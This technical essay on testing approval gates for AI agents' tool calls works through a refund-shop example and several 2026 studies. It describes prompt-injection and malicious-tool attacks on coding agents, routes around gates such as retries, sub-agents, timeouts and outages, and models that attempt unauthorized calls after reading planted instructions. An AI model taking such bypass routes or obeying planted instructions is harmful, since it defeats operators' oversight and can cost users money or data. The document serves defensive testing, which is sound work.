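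Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of attacking a coding agent, which gave 340 attacks:

| | Without a gate | With AgentBouncer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.41% | 10.59% |
| Coding tasks solved, no attack | 71.47% | 72.94% |
| Legitimate tool calls that failed because of the gate | – | 0.25% |
| Average time per task | 60 seconds | 108 seconds |

The gate added $0.0036 per task in model costs. It denied at least one system call in 3.42% of legitimate tool calls, but most tools still worked. For example, the command that lists files shows a user's ID number if it can't look up the name.

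A check on tool calls misses what happens inside a tool, as the results for malicious tools show most clearly. Drift, which compares each tool call with a plan, stopped none of the 85 malicious-tool attacks. AgentSpec, which matches calls against written rules, let 89% succeed, and most of the rest failed only because its rules had already blocked legitimate work. With AgentBouncer, 7% succeeded. Joos and Pradel adapted the rival systems to their own agent, which may have put them at some disadvantage, but no adaptation would let a check on tool calls detect a deletion inside a tool.

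Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. AgentBouncer's model also doesn't receive the content that a program writes to a file, which helps explain why 5 of 20 attempts to plant code in a user's shell settings succeeded. It also can't easily detect a change that causes damage after the agent has finished, such as code that a later automated build will run. All the results come from one agent working on one kind of task.

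### At the edge of a virtual machine

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the gate further out, where the small virtual machine that runs the agent connects to the outside. The machine has three such connections: the working folder, the network and the user's terminal. A tool call, a shell command and a script the agent wrote all reach the gate as the same kinds of file operations and network requests. The developer doesn't have to find the routes inside the machine, because they all end at these connections.

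Kairos can also hold a change while the agent continues. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer and delays requests whose answers the agent doesn't need yet. It releases an operation under a written policy if the values that direct it, such as a recipient, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive any sensitive data involved. A model decides doubtful cases before the operation becomes irreversible.

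On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to redirect an agent, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every doubtful case, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Having the model judge doubtful cases therefore let the agent complete more tasks without a measurable loss of safety on this benchmark.

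However, the 2.7% was measured on simulated tool calls, not at the edge of a virtual machine. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so there are no file operations or requests to intercept. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event for Kairos. The result therefore tests the policy and the model but provides little evidence about coverage. The adapter also supplied the tool's name and arguments. In real use, Kairos would receive only a path or a web request and would have to infer the purpose, so its decisions could be worse. AgentBouncer's figures come from real system calls and are stronger evidence for a gate at this level.

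Hempel and colleagues measured the overhead of the real boundary at about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per request, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to answer. Calls to the deciding model increased token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack. Son's kernel gate is slower because it consults a model on every call that passes its first checks. The model check takes roughly 358 milliseconds, while all the other checks together take 11 microseconds.

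Kairos leaves one connection open by design, the one to the model's provider. It records this traffic but always releases it, because the agent can't work without its model. If the provider also runs tools on its own servers, their effects never cross the edge of the virtual machine. OpenAI's hosted tools work this way, and OpenAI's tool guardrails don't cover them. An operator who needs to control such a tool has to switch it off or rely on the provider's settings.

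### With the only credentials

The remaining option is to make bypass paths useless instead of finding them all. Suppose the shop stores its payment key only in a separate refund service, which checks the verdict on each refund, adds the key and sends the request. A forgotten script can still contact the payment company, but the company will reject a request without the key. This arrangement would help SoundGate most, because each tool is supposed to call SoundGate before it acts, and a tool that its developer forgot to connect could no longer make payments.

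Weng and colleagues call a condition "capability-bound" if a component can't violate it because it lacks the means. Where they judged that a condition needed this protection, programs provided it in 25% of cases, relied on a check in code in 40%, and relied on an instruction to the model in 8%. Developers seem to find it easier to add a check than to take a credential away.

A restricted key is only a partial substitute for the check. Stripe lets a business limit the operations that a key permits, so a shop could give its agent a key that can issue refunds but not change payout accounts. Mellafe Zuvic considers this valuable but coarse, because the key doesn't determine whether a particular customer should receive a particular amount. The refund service still needs the call's arguments and the order's history to check that, so a restricted key works best with a gate in the dispatcher.

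None of these systems was tested with the gate as the sole holder of a key, so there are no measurements of how this affects speed and reliability. The refund service adds a network request to each payment, and refunds stop when it is down. It also protects only payments. A coding agent that can delete files needs no credential to do so, so the operating system or a virtual machine is a better place for a check on deletions. The arrangement also fails if a second key exists, for example in an old configuration file. After moving the key, the shop should cancel the old one and issue a new one that only the refund service receives.

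## Testing that a blocked call has no effect

A shop that has put an approval check on every route to a refund still has to test that a blocked refund stays unpaid. A reliable test attempts a forbidden refund and counts the payments, ignoring the program's return value and log. PraisonAI's approval loop would have passed a test that checked the return value, because it returned "tool_rejected" after the tool had already run. Patchwork would have passed a test that looked for the denial in its log.

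### A counter in place of the tool

The simplest version replaces the refund tool with a function that records each payment but sends no money:

```
payments = []

function issue_refund(order, amount, card):
    payments.append((order, amount, card))
    return "confirmation 5501"
```

The test makes the gate refuse, runs the rest of the program as usual, and requires the list to be empty. A list is better than a yes-or-no flag because it also shows whether a refund ran twice.

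This counter misses a refund made through `adjust_order`. A fake payment provider that records every request catches it, along with any script or forgotten tool that pays through the same provider. The equivalent test for a coding agent compares the protected files before and after the run. Eisele points out in a DZone article that a path can start in a permitted folder but lead through a symbolic link to the protected configuration file, so the path in the call doesn't show which file changed.

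The record of effects should also be separate from the program under test. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a runtime that passes agents' requests to outside suppliers, and counted effects in a ledger that the runtime could not write to. In 60 tests, they killed the process partway through a request and restarted it. All 60 runs ended with a success status, but in 25 the supplier's action had happened more than once, so a success status is not enough to tell how many times an action happened. The 25 is not a failure rate, because they deliberately included setups with no saved state or with suppliers that don't recognize a repeated request.

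The test also needs a fake gate that sends its replies over the real connection. If the test replaces `ask_gate` with a function that returns a verdict directly, it skips the code that reads replies, where many of these defects are. When the gate and the agent program come from different companies, the test has to run both companies' code. A test that ran the real Claude Code with a harmless tool would have exposed Patchwork's bug.

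Finally, the test replaces the model with a short script that always proposes the refund. A real model might decline to propose it, which would leave the gate untested.

Testing that a blocked call has no effect is different from testing that the verdict is correct. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a tool that checks recorded agent runs each time a Java program is built, and a test fails if the tool's verdict on a run differs from the expected one. This is a good way to test rules, but skyvern's policy engine would pass such a test because it correctly denied the harmful click every time.

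### Fifty blocked refunds and five paid ones

The gate can withhold an accept in ten ways that are worth testing. Four are verdicts: refuse, defer, ask and revise. The other six are faults: an exception, a timeout, an unreachable gate, a malformed reply, an empty reply and an unknown verdict. The refund can reach the gate by five paths:

- **Main:** the agent calls `issue_refund` and the gate responds.
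- **Retry:** the gate accepts the first attempt, but the provider declines the card. The program tries again, and the gate's response to the second attempt is the one under test.
- **Resume:** the gate defers the refund, and the program stops and restarts. The test then applies to the new decision.
- **Parallel:** the agent proposes two refunds in one turn. The gate accepts the other one.
- **Sub-agent:** the agent hands the complaint to a second agent, which calls the tool.

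Testing each of the ten responses on each of the five paths gives 50 tests, which pass only if no payment is made for order 1042. In five more tests, one per path, the gate accepts the call, and the test passes only if exactly one payment is made.

```
function run_case(path, response):
    provider = fake_provider()
    gate     = fake_gate(path, response)
    shop     = start_real_program(gate, provider, limit = 50 ms)
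    path.run(shop, order = 1042)
    wait_for_all_work_to_finish(shop)
    return provider.payments(1042), gate.times_given(response)

for path in PATHS:
    for response in NON_ACCEPT_VERDICTS + FAULTS:
        payments, given = run_case(path, response)
        require payments == 0
        require given >= 1
    payments, given = run_case(path, "accept")
    require payments == 1
```

`run_case` waits because a worker thread can make a payment after the program has reported that it stopped, as Khan's tests of agent frameworks showed. In the timeout test, the fake gate should reply "accept" after the time limit has passed, and a program that acts on this late reply fails the test. To simulate an unreachable gate, the fake gate closes the connection without replying, so it can still count the attempt.

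It also helps to record how many payments the provider had received when the gate returned its verdict. That number should be zero, even in the accept tests. Without this check, a tool that starts before the verdict would pass the accept tests.

Suppose the shop runs all 55 tests on a program with three defects. The program treats a timeout as approval, its retry handler pays without asking the gate, and its second agent has a misspelled tool name and so can't pay anyone. The tests would count these payments:

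| Gate's response | Main | Retry | Resume | Parallel | Sub-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refuse | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| defer | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ask | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| revise | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exception | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| timeout | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | 0 |
| unreachable gate | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| malformed reply | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
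| empty reply | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unknown verdict | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| accept (should be 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

A row of ones suggests a faulty handler that several paths share, while a column of ones suggests a path that bypasses the gate. The missing payment in the last row of the sub-agent column shows that this agent couldn't have paid under any verdict, so the column's ten zeros are not evidence that the gate works. This program would have passed a test suite with only one accepted and one refused refund on the main path.

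The accept tests use a single harmless refund, so they would not detect a gate that refuses too much. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which evaluates models as guardrails, recommends setting a list of lawful requests in advance and requiring every new version to keep allowing them. In its experiments, one way of using the model Qwen3.5-27B as a reviewer blocked every forbidden effect but rejected some lawful requests in every repetition. For the shop, the list might include a partial refund and a refund to a replacement card.

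### What Yuan and colleagues found in error handlers

Six of the ten rows test error handling, even though that code seldom runs. The best evidence for testing it so heavily predates AI agents. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. It classed 48 of them as catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data.

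In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the program had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. Wrong error handling played a part in only 25% of the other failures. Yuan and colleagues divided the catastrophic cases as follows:

| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| handler caught too many kinds of error and shut everything down | 8% |
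| handler contained only a note to finish it later | 2% |
| handler was wrong in a way that any test reaching it would have exposed | 23% |
| handler had a more complex bug | 34% |
| not caused by error handling | 8% |

Simple tests or careful review could have caught the failures in the first four rows, which add up to 58%. In one HBase failure, the program was splitting a data region and removed the old region's record before creating the new regions. The split then failed, the handler logged the error, and the data was lost. The gptme handler that "auto-allowed" a call after an exception also logged the error and continued.

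Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each error handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it, because random faults may never produce the rare sequence that triggers the handler. The six fault rows apply this method to the gate. Such tests are usually practical to write, because a unit test, which runs a small part of a program by itself, could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures.

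The percentages don't carry over to agents, because the study covered only serious bug reports from data systems and looked at outages instead of missing approvals. Its second row also shows the danger of shutting down the whole system in response to an error. In one case, a handler meant for a single kind of error shut down every data server in an HDFS cluster after a brief glitch. An integration that fails closed should block the affected refund and keep running.

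### Injecting faults and checking that they fired

The fake gate is a simple form of fault injection, which means causing an error on purpose to see how the program responds. In larger systems, testers usually put an interceptor on the connection instead of changing the program. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) did this in five agent systems, with interceptors between each agent and its tools, its model, its guardrail checks and the other agents it delegates to. Because the agents' own logic didn't have to change, the same faults could be injected at the same points in all five systems.

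A fault tests the program only if the program encounters it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment on how agents recover from errors, timeouts fired in 99% of the trials meant to contain them. Two faults that could fire only when the agent called a particular tool did so in just 71% and 74% of trials. If unfired faults counted as successes, more than a quarter of the results for those two faults could be meaningless. The pseudocode guards against this by checking `given >= 1`.

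A restart test needs to kill the process. A test that only calls the resume function leaves everything in memory, so it can pass even if the program never saved the pending refund. Waghmare and Sufi ended a process abruptly at three points: before the effect, after the effect but before the reply, and after the reply had reached the runtime but not the caller. The shop's resume tests should do the same and include a crash just after payment.

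### Testing a rule with random inputs

Somebody has to think of each of the 55 tests. Property-based testing works differently: the programmer writes down a rule that should always hold, and a library generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for a counterexample. For refunds, the rule could be:

```
after every step of any sequence of
proposals, verdicts, faults, retries and restarts:

    payments(call) <= accepts(call)
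```

Here a call includes its arguments. The library has to check the rule after every step, because a payment made two seconds before it is accepted breaks the rule, but a check run only at the end would miss this.

Most libraries of this kind also shorten the failing sequences they find. A random sequence of 40 steps that ends in an unapproved refund might shrink to three: the gate defers, the program restarts, and the next check times out. A programmer would struggle to guess that sequence but can easily debug it. Khan used randomized inputs of this kind to find the missing test in an early version of SoundGate.

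The same method can test how the code handles the gate's replies. The library generates replies other than the exact word "accept" and checks that none of them triggers a payment. If the parser only checks whether the reply contains "accept", the reply "unacceptable" will trigger one.

More test inputs help only if they differ in a way that matters to the program. Waghmare and Sufi ran each of their faults with 50 different sets of data, and they note that this does not make 50 independent kinds of fault. Similarly, testing a thousand refund amounts on the main path would never reveal a retry that skips the approval check.

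### Deleting the refusal

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. The programmer breaks the program on purpose, runs the tests, and sees whether any of them fails. If none does, the tests would also miss the same defect if somebody introduced it by accident. These are five deliberate changes to a correct version of the refund program:

| Change | One accept and one refuse test, main path | Failures among the 55 tests |
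| --- | --- | --- |
| delete the `if` and always pay | caught | 50 |
| replace `== "accept"` with `!= "refuse"` | missed | 20 |
| return true from the exception handler | missed | 25 |
| retry without asking the gate | missed | 10 |
| never pay | caught | 5 |

The second change passes the small suite because its gate only accepts or refuses. In the full set, the change causes a payment on all five paths for the defer, ask, revise and unknown verdicts.

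Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this systematically to a program he had written to check whether published test results match the evidence that comes with them. He disabled each of the 112 statements that could reject a submission, one at a time, and ran all his tests. For 75 of the 112 statements, every test still passed. He had built a set of 16 forged submissions to prove that the program could reject them, but this set revealed only 10 of the 112 disabled statements.

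He then compared two remedies. The first was to fix four forgeries he had found by hand and write tests for each. The fixes added seven new statements, and 39 of the resulting 119 were protected, but none of the original 112 gained protection. The second was to write a test for each unprotected refusal, which raised the total to 112 of 119, and later to all 146 in a larger version. The second result partly follows from the method, because he wrote those tests to catch exactly these deletions. The first is more informative because it shows that a team that writes a test only after each incident may leave most of its refusals untested.

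Hill's 33% comes from his own program, which checks evidence rather than gating tool calls, so other projects may do better or worse. Waghmare and Sufi disabled five protections in their runtime, one at a time, and their 43 test cases detected all five changes. They chose the five themselves, though, so the result doesn't show that the tests would detect other deletions.

A perfect mutation score doesn't prove that the tests expect the right results. gptme's test of its exception handler passed only if the call went through, so a mutation tool would have reported that the faulty handler was well tested. Measuring tools can also be wrong. Hill describes seven occasions when his own tools reported success without measuring anything, including one with a perfect score.

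### A silent hook in Crush

The open-source coding agent Crush has tests of this kind in *hooked_tool_test.go*. Crush lets users attach a hook that runs before each tool call. If the hook returns "allow", Crush marks the call as approved and skips the permission prompt. If the hook ends without printing anything, that does not count as approval, so the user should still see the prompt.

The test for that case works roughly like this:

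```
hook = "exit 0"                      # prints nothing
tool = wrap(fake_tool, hook)
tool.run(call_2)

granted, error = permissions.request(call_2, cancelled = true)
require error
require not granted
```

The fake tool runs in this test. Crush requests permission after the hook runs, but the fake tool doesn't make that request, so the test makes it instead. Nobody is there to answer the prompt, so the test cancels the request in advance, and the resulting error indicates that Crush was about to show the prompt. A companion test uses a hook that prints "allow" and checks that permission is granted without a prompt. Together, the tests would catch a change that made Crush treat a hook's silence as approval.

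The silent test would pass even on a call that Crush had wrongly marked as approved if the permission code checks for cancellation before it checks for the approval mark. A third test, with an approving hook and a cancelled request, would show which check comes first. A stricter version would give the fake tool a permission request and a counter, leave the prompt unanswered, and require a count of zero.

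Another test in the file comes closer to that. In it, a hook refuses a shell command by exiting with code 2, and the test checks that the fake tool was never called. The fake records only whether it ran, not how many times, which is enough to test a refusal.

The file also requires that a sub-agent's tools do not get the hook, so a hook that forbids a shell command would not run through this wrapper when a sub-agent proposes the same command. That may be deliberate, and permission prompts may still apply, but users who rely on the hook should know about it. Anyone who extends the hook to sub-agents will have to change the test first.

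### When the model refuses first

The tests so far use a scripted model. Testing with a real model is still useful because it shows which calls the model proposes and whether they take routes missing from the matrix. But the count can be zero for reasons unrelated to the gate.

Weng and colleagues tried to trigger the 60 defects they had judged exploitable. For each of the 58 that depended on a model's reply, they tried up to ten wordings of an attack on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and repeated the first successful wording five times. They also sent the same request through a trusted channel to check that the program would act on it. Of the 60 defects, 22 never triggered. In 15 of those, the model or its provider's safety layer refused to produce the harmful value. In OpenManus, for example, which runs Python code that the model writes, the model detected the planted instruction in all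 ten attempts, but the program still lacked the necessary check.

Such a refusal may disappear when the shop changes models. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models that read planted instructions in a sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted the unauthorized call, while GPT-4o mini attempted it every time. The average attempt rate was 18.9% for the 15 flagship models and 60.3% for the 12 cheaper ones. A shop could test an ungated refund tool with Gemini, count zero payments, then switch to a cheaper model and start paying attackers even though its own code had not changed.

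The agent may also stop because of something it reads during the run. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same outcome but give the agent different information. If the agent happens to look up order 1042 and finds last week's refund, it may drop the request before there is a call for the gate to block.

Live tests need to count both the forbidden calls the model proposed and the ones that had an effect, because a run tests the gate only if the model proposes a forbidden call.

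### What zero failures in n runs can establish

If a failure has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n        because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
```

Khan's 1,200 live runs with SoundGate produced no leaks, which puts the 95% upper bound on the leak rate at about 3/1,200, or 0.25%. At 10,000 calls a day, that would still allow up to 25 leaks a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a leak. The 3/n approximation is poor for ten runs, where it gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%.

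Only runs in which the model proposes the risky pattern count toward n, so n is usually smaller than the total number of runs. Without SoundGate, the models proposed the pattern in 215 of 1,200 runs. If they proposed it about as often with SoundGate in place, only about 215 runs tested SoundGate, and the bound is 1.4%. The runs also came from four models on three tasks, so the bound applies to similar work and not to agents in general.

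A scripted test of deterministic code, such as the empty-reply test, gives the same result every time, so the formula is not suited to it. Running the test 1,200 times adds nothing to the first run, while one run on a new path may find a defect. Repetition does help with the parallel, timeout and resume tests, because their results can depend on which thread finishes first.

### Testing a repair

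Once a test has exposed a defect, it should stay in the suite. But a repair that passes this one test may have closed only one form of the problem. Weng and colleagues patched the 38 defects they had managed to trigger, then repeated the original attack and one variant on each patched program, and looked for neighbouring routes:

| Test after the patch | Defects |
| --- | --- |
| original attack fails | 38 of 38 |
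| variant fails | 35 of 38 |
| no variant or neighbouring route left | 23 of 38 |

Testing only the original attack would have shown complete success, even though 15 defects remained partly open. Closing some of them required a judgment about meaning that a fixed rule can't make. Closing others required a boundary around code running inside the program's own process. In three cases, the remaining risk lay outside the missing condition or the project had deliberately accepted it.

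The projects' existing tests ran offline for 19 of the patched defects, and all passed. This suggests the patches broke nothing those tests cover, but it is weak evidence that the repairs work, because the same tests were in place while the defects were live. Weng and colleagues also tried three repairs that only labelled outside text as untrusted in the prompt. One worked, one changed nothing, and in the third case there was no effect to remove.

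The shop's equivalent of a variant is the next column of the matrix. After the shop repairs a handler that paid on a timeout, it should run all five timeout tests, not just the one that failed.

### Two suites of 48 attacks

Two gates for tool calls each have a perfect score on a test suite of 48 cases. One is Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, which applies fixed rules. The other is the firewall described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which intercepts tool calls in 14 agent frameworks and sends them to a separate gateway program for a decision.

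The 48 attacks on Aegis include 11 attempts to smuggle commands into database queries, 11 planted instructions, 8 attacks through shell commands and 7 through file paths. The other 11 target sensitive files, hide text deep inside the arguments, or send data out. Aegis blocked all 48. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all 6 were database queries containing "OR". The 500 calls are a much better control than the ten ScopeGate received. But Yuan, Su and Zhao took the attacks from published techniques, and Aegis looks for patterns typical of such techniques, so blocking every attack mainly shows that the patterns work as intended. The suite has no attacks for one of Aegis's seven detection categories, leaks of personal data.

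The suites vary the call's argument far more than the gate's behaviour. Nearly all 96 cases fall into one cell of the matrix, a refusal on the main path. ScopeGate's suite covers slightly more, because it includes values that make an ordinary lookup raise an exception, and ScopeGate turns exceptions into denials. Neither evaluation reports testing a retry, a resumed run or a sub-agent.

The most important test missing from Aegis's published evaluation is a gateway outage. The gateway is a separate program, so it can crash, hang or become unreachable while the agent keeps running. The evaluation covers detection, delay and false alarms, but doesn't report what happens to a tool call if the gateway is down or if a reviewer lets the five-minute limit pass. Stopping the gateway and counting the calls that still take effect would settle the first case in minutes. ScopeGate ran inside the agent's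 own program, where this fault can't occur. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that operators could also run ScopeGate as a separate service, and expects the same protection as long as every call passes through it. That setup would need new tests because a separate service can time out or lose replies.

ScopeGate does have one test of the right form, the payout change that Mellafe Zuvic also ran through LangChain's default dispatcher. The call worked through the dispatcher but left no recorded effect when run through ScopeGate, which is evidence that the gate stopped it. For 48 clean cases, the 3/n formula would give a bound of about 6%, but it doesn't apply to either suite because the attacks were chosen deliberately rather than drawn at random from real traffic.

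### Checks in production

Tests check the program as the shop understands it. In production, somebody may add a tool, change a time limit or update a library, and the gate can stop working even though no test has changed. The shop can look for this by comparing the gate's decisions with what the payment company did.

Patchwork's bug came to light when someone noticed a denial and a completion for the same call in the log. A program can make that comparison every day, but it is better to start from the payments than from the denials:

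```
for payment in provider.list_refunds(yesterday):
    accept = find_accept(payment.permit_number)
    if accept is missing
       or accept.arguments != payment.arguments
       or accept.already_matched:
        alert(payment)
    else:
        accept.already_matched = true
```

Checking each denial for a matching payment finds refunds that the shop paid even though the gate refused them. It misses refunds that never reached the gate, because they have no denial to check. Checking that each payment has its own accept finds both kinds, as well as a second payment made on a single accept. The list of payments has to come from the payment company, because the shop's own log may omit the payments that bypassed the gate.

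The comparison works only if each refund request carries its permit number to the payment company. Refunds that employees make by hand need their own label, or they will trigger alerts every day and people will stop reading them. The comparison comes too late to stop the first payment, but it limits how long the problem lasts. Patchwork's denials had no effect for about two months, and a daily check could have exposed that on the first day a denied call ran.

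A daily trial call gives an earlier warning. The shop proposes a one-cent refund to its own card, which the gate should always refuse, and then checks that the money does not arrive. This catches a broken main path even on days when no customer asks for a forbidden refund.

Outages are rarer, so the shop has to stage them. It should disconnect the gate first in a test copy of the system, then in the live one for a few minutes at a quiet hour, with a low limit on refunds in case the block fails. While the gate is disconnected, there should be no new payments or, if the shop has chosen to let small refunds through, exactly the ones its rule allows. Employees should also confirm that they received an alert and know how to handle an urgent refund.

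The rehearsal continues after the gate comes back. Starting a service was among the triggers in 58% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, and a restarting gate has to handle a backlog of held refunds along with retries, expired approvals and repeat requests from customers. Each held refund should go through the gate again, and each one the gate accepts should appear exactly once in the payment company's records.
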